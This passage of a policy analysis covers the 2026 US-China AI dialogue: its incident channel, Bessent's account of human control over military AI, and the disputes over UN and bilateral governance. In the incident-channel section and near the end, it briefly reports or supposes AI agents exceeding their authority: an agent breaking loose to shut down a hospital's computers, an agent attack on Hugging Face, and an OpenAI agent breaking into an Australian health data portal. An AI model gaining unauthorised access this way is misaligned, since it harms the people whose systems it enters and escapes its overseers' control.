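Observers also disagreed about why Washington wanted to talk. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration feared that Beijing was gaining the advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, instead thought Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident that America was ahead. If Chan is right, a Chinese model that erased the American lead could make Washington less willing to talk, even though Chinese restraint would then be more valuable.

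China and the United States took four months to hold the first session of their AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the session had taken place during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Scott Bessent the American side, according to 聯合新聞網. Sheehan had expected He Lifeng to be the natural choice.

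Putting AI under the trade talks gives it powerful sponsors who can offer something in return, such as easier access to chips. It also places AI safety alongside tariffs and investment disputes, in the hands of officials with little technical expertise. China's Foreign Ministry did not seem to be in charge of the new dialogue. When Bloomberg asked in October when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, spokesperson Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the financial site 华尔街见闻.

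At their summit in Washington that September, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the talks begun in this first session. The White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry described both in almost the same words. The clearest difference was that the White House wrote that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI".

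The term "super intelligence" could matter in a later negotiation because it usually means AI far more capable than people, and an agreement limited to such systems might not cover any existing model. The White House uses the term for all AI, so a treaty would need its own definition. The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

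Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that on 28 September Guo called the AI dialogue "integral" to the stable relationship China wants with the United States. This gives Beijing a reason to continue the talks while relations are good, but it also means that a dispute over another issue could end them, as when China suspended arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

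### What the incident channel still lacks

The White House did not define what counts as an incident for the US-China incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company breaks loose and shuts down an American hospital's computers. Chan told VOA that the two countries would probably focus on cases of this kind, which cause serious physical or economic harm. A useful warning would require roughly these steps:

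1. The company notices what has happened and tells its government, as Chinese law already requires for serious cybersecurity incidents. If the roles were reversed, the lack of a general federal duty in America would matter.
2. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report abroad. The two governments have not published a threshold.
3. Someone who understands the technology contacts a known counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that nobody had publicly said who would staff the channel.
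4. The other government checks the warning and acts on it, for instance by disconnecting the affected systems. Neither government has explained what should follow an alert.
5. Both protect the details. Paul Triolo thinks the channel will last only if they handle sensitive information well, since a warning can reveal a weakness in the sender's systems or the receiver's.

The threshold for an alert would determine how often anyone used the channel. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger one. That test might have required Washington to tell Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face. Chan's stricter test probably would not have, because nobody reported serious physical or economic damage. American companies would probably oppose a low threshold because it would help China learn about American failures early.

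Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The affected government may struggle to tell them apart. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks a hotline could help, because neither country now has a clear way to assure the other that a stray agent isn't a deliberate attack. But a government that had launched an attack could also call it an accident. To be believed, a government denying an attack would have to share technical evidence, such as the agent's logs, which would require more trust than a telephone call.

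The two militaries have a more developed channel of this kind for ships and aircraft. They have a written set of rules for encounters at sea and in the air, review it every year, and met again in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI channel has no published rules for officials to review.

In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Nothing published by early December shows that the channel works or that anyone has used it.

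### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

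These are different standards. An air defence system that fires at incoming missiles on its own would break a rule requiring human involvement in *any* military decision, but it might be allowed if the rule covered only *major* actions. Bessent also left open whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation and let the machine choose the targets, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

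The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI and joint work on its safety risks, but did not mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding Bessent described.

Perhaps Xi agreed to the military point in conversation and his officials left it out, or perhaps Bessent turned Xi's general phrase into a more specific promise. China's defence ministry had already said in March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, which gives the first explanation some support. However, Beijing published its agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons in 2024, so its silence this time is a reason for caution. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's account, an American negotiator could not safely treat it as a Chinese commitment.

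Both militaries also have a strong reason to interpret any such promise loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would still give final approval, but might have only seconds to consider whether the machine was right.

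On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a three-country peace declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) lists its four points, which cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. None of them mentions AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

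### The November session and the Miami summit

The official AI dialogue, due by the end of November, was separate from the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing for it as part of the trade talks. Bessent had said on 10 November that preparations were under way.

It is unclear whether the officials met. Neither government appears to have published a result, a list of participants or a new date by early December. The officials may have met without announcing it, since technical talks don't always produce a statement, or the two sides may have postponed the session. The chip rule Washington issued on 16 November would have given Beijing a reason to delay, but no Chinese official is known to have cited it as one.

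The planned agenda was about safety rather than the speed of AI development. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. In September he had also mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These subjects resemble the first two levels of Amodei's plan. Bessent did not mention limits on recursive self-improvement or computing power.

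American specialists had low expectations too. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the relationship might not allow much more than the modest September results. He thought China was close enough to catching up that it would hesitate to cooperate. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

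Trump and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying the administration was open to "a deal of some kind" with China. He was talking about the relationship as a whole, so his remark is weak evidence about a deal on AI.

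The same article shows that even an easier agreement can move slowly. The two militaries have been working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, which should be easier because governments know far more about preventing collisions at sea than about controlling AI agents. Beijing revealed the memorandum after Xi's September visit, but in November it was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

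A wider agreement in Miami looks less likely than another bilateral one. Stan reports that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Who gets a vote

China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, but the United States under Trump rejects global rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, welcomed the dialogue with Beijing but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said Washington would reject any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, though he added, "We have to be careful."

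Each government prefers the arrangement that gives it more influence. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and the many members that want cheaper access to AI are likely to sympathise with China's complaints about chip controls. China also has a veto in the Security Council, which can issue binding decisions. Beijing can therefore use the UN to build majorities against American policy with little risk that the UN will impose anything on China.

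In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel has no power over any company. Its experts summarise research on non-military AI but do not prescribe policy, and the dialogue lets governments compare their approaches. If the United States fears that these bodies will control AI, its objection is to powers they might gain later. The General Assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

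American opposition could end under a later administration. In 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

China also works outside the UN. Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and China and its partners founded it the following July. Its stated aims are to share innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and standards. None of these aims would limit a training run. Asia Times described the 28 countries that formed AI partnerships with China that month as mainly from the Global South. If the organisation's members are similar, few of them could train a frontier model.

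Beijing still objects to American-led groups. In November a reporter asked Mao about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries, apparently its new supply chain accord. She answered that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news site 界面. This objection applies more strongly to a group designed to exclude China than to a bilateral deal that China would join. Beijing does accept bilateral dialogues, and in November it agreed to one with Australia on AI safety, governance and applications, 聯合新聞網 reported.

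Australia has a particular interest in such contacts because one of OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal there. A channel between the US and China would not require either government to warn Australia. A shared system for reporting incidents would benefit more countries, and it would be fairly easy to negotiate at the UN because members could agree to exchange warnings without accepting limits on their own companies.

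An agreement to slow frontier AI between China and the United States alone would cover nearly all the companies it needed to restrain at first. The UN General Assembly could recommend a limit but not enforce one. The Security Council could make a limit binding, but only if neither China nor the United States vetoed it.

A bilateral deal would eventually need other countries to join, because developers could move to places it doesn't cover and Chinese companies already train models in foreign data centres. The two governments might therefore negotiate the limits themselves and then invite others, perhaps with the UN's endorsement. That order would let Beijing keep the UN involved. Washington would still have to accept some international rules, but it might find rules written with one other government easier to defend at home than rules from a UN majority.

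The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and more than 100 countries later joined. China, then a year away from its first nuclear test, denounced the treaty as an attempt to protect the existing nuclear powers' monopoly and never signed. A country close to building its own frontier models could make the same complaint against the United States and China if they reached an agreement on AI.
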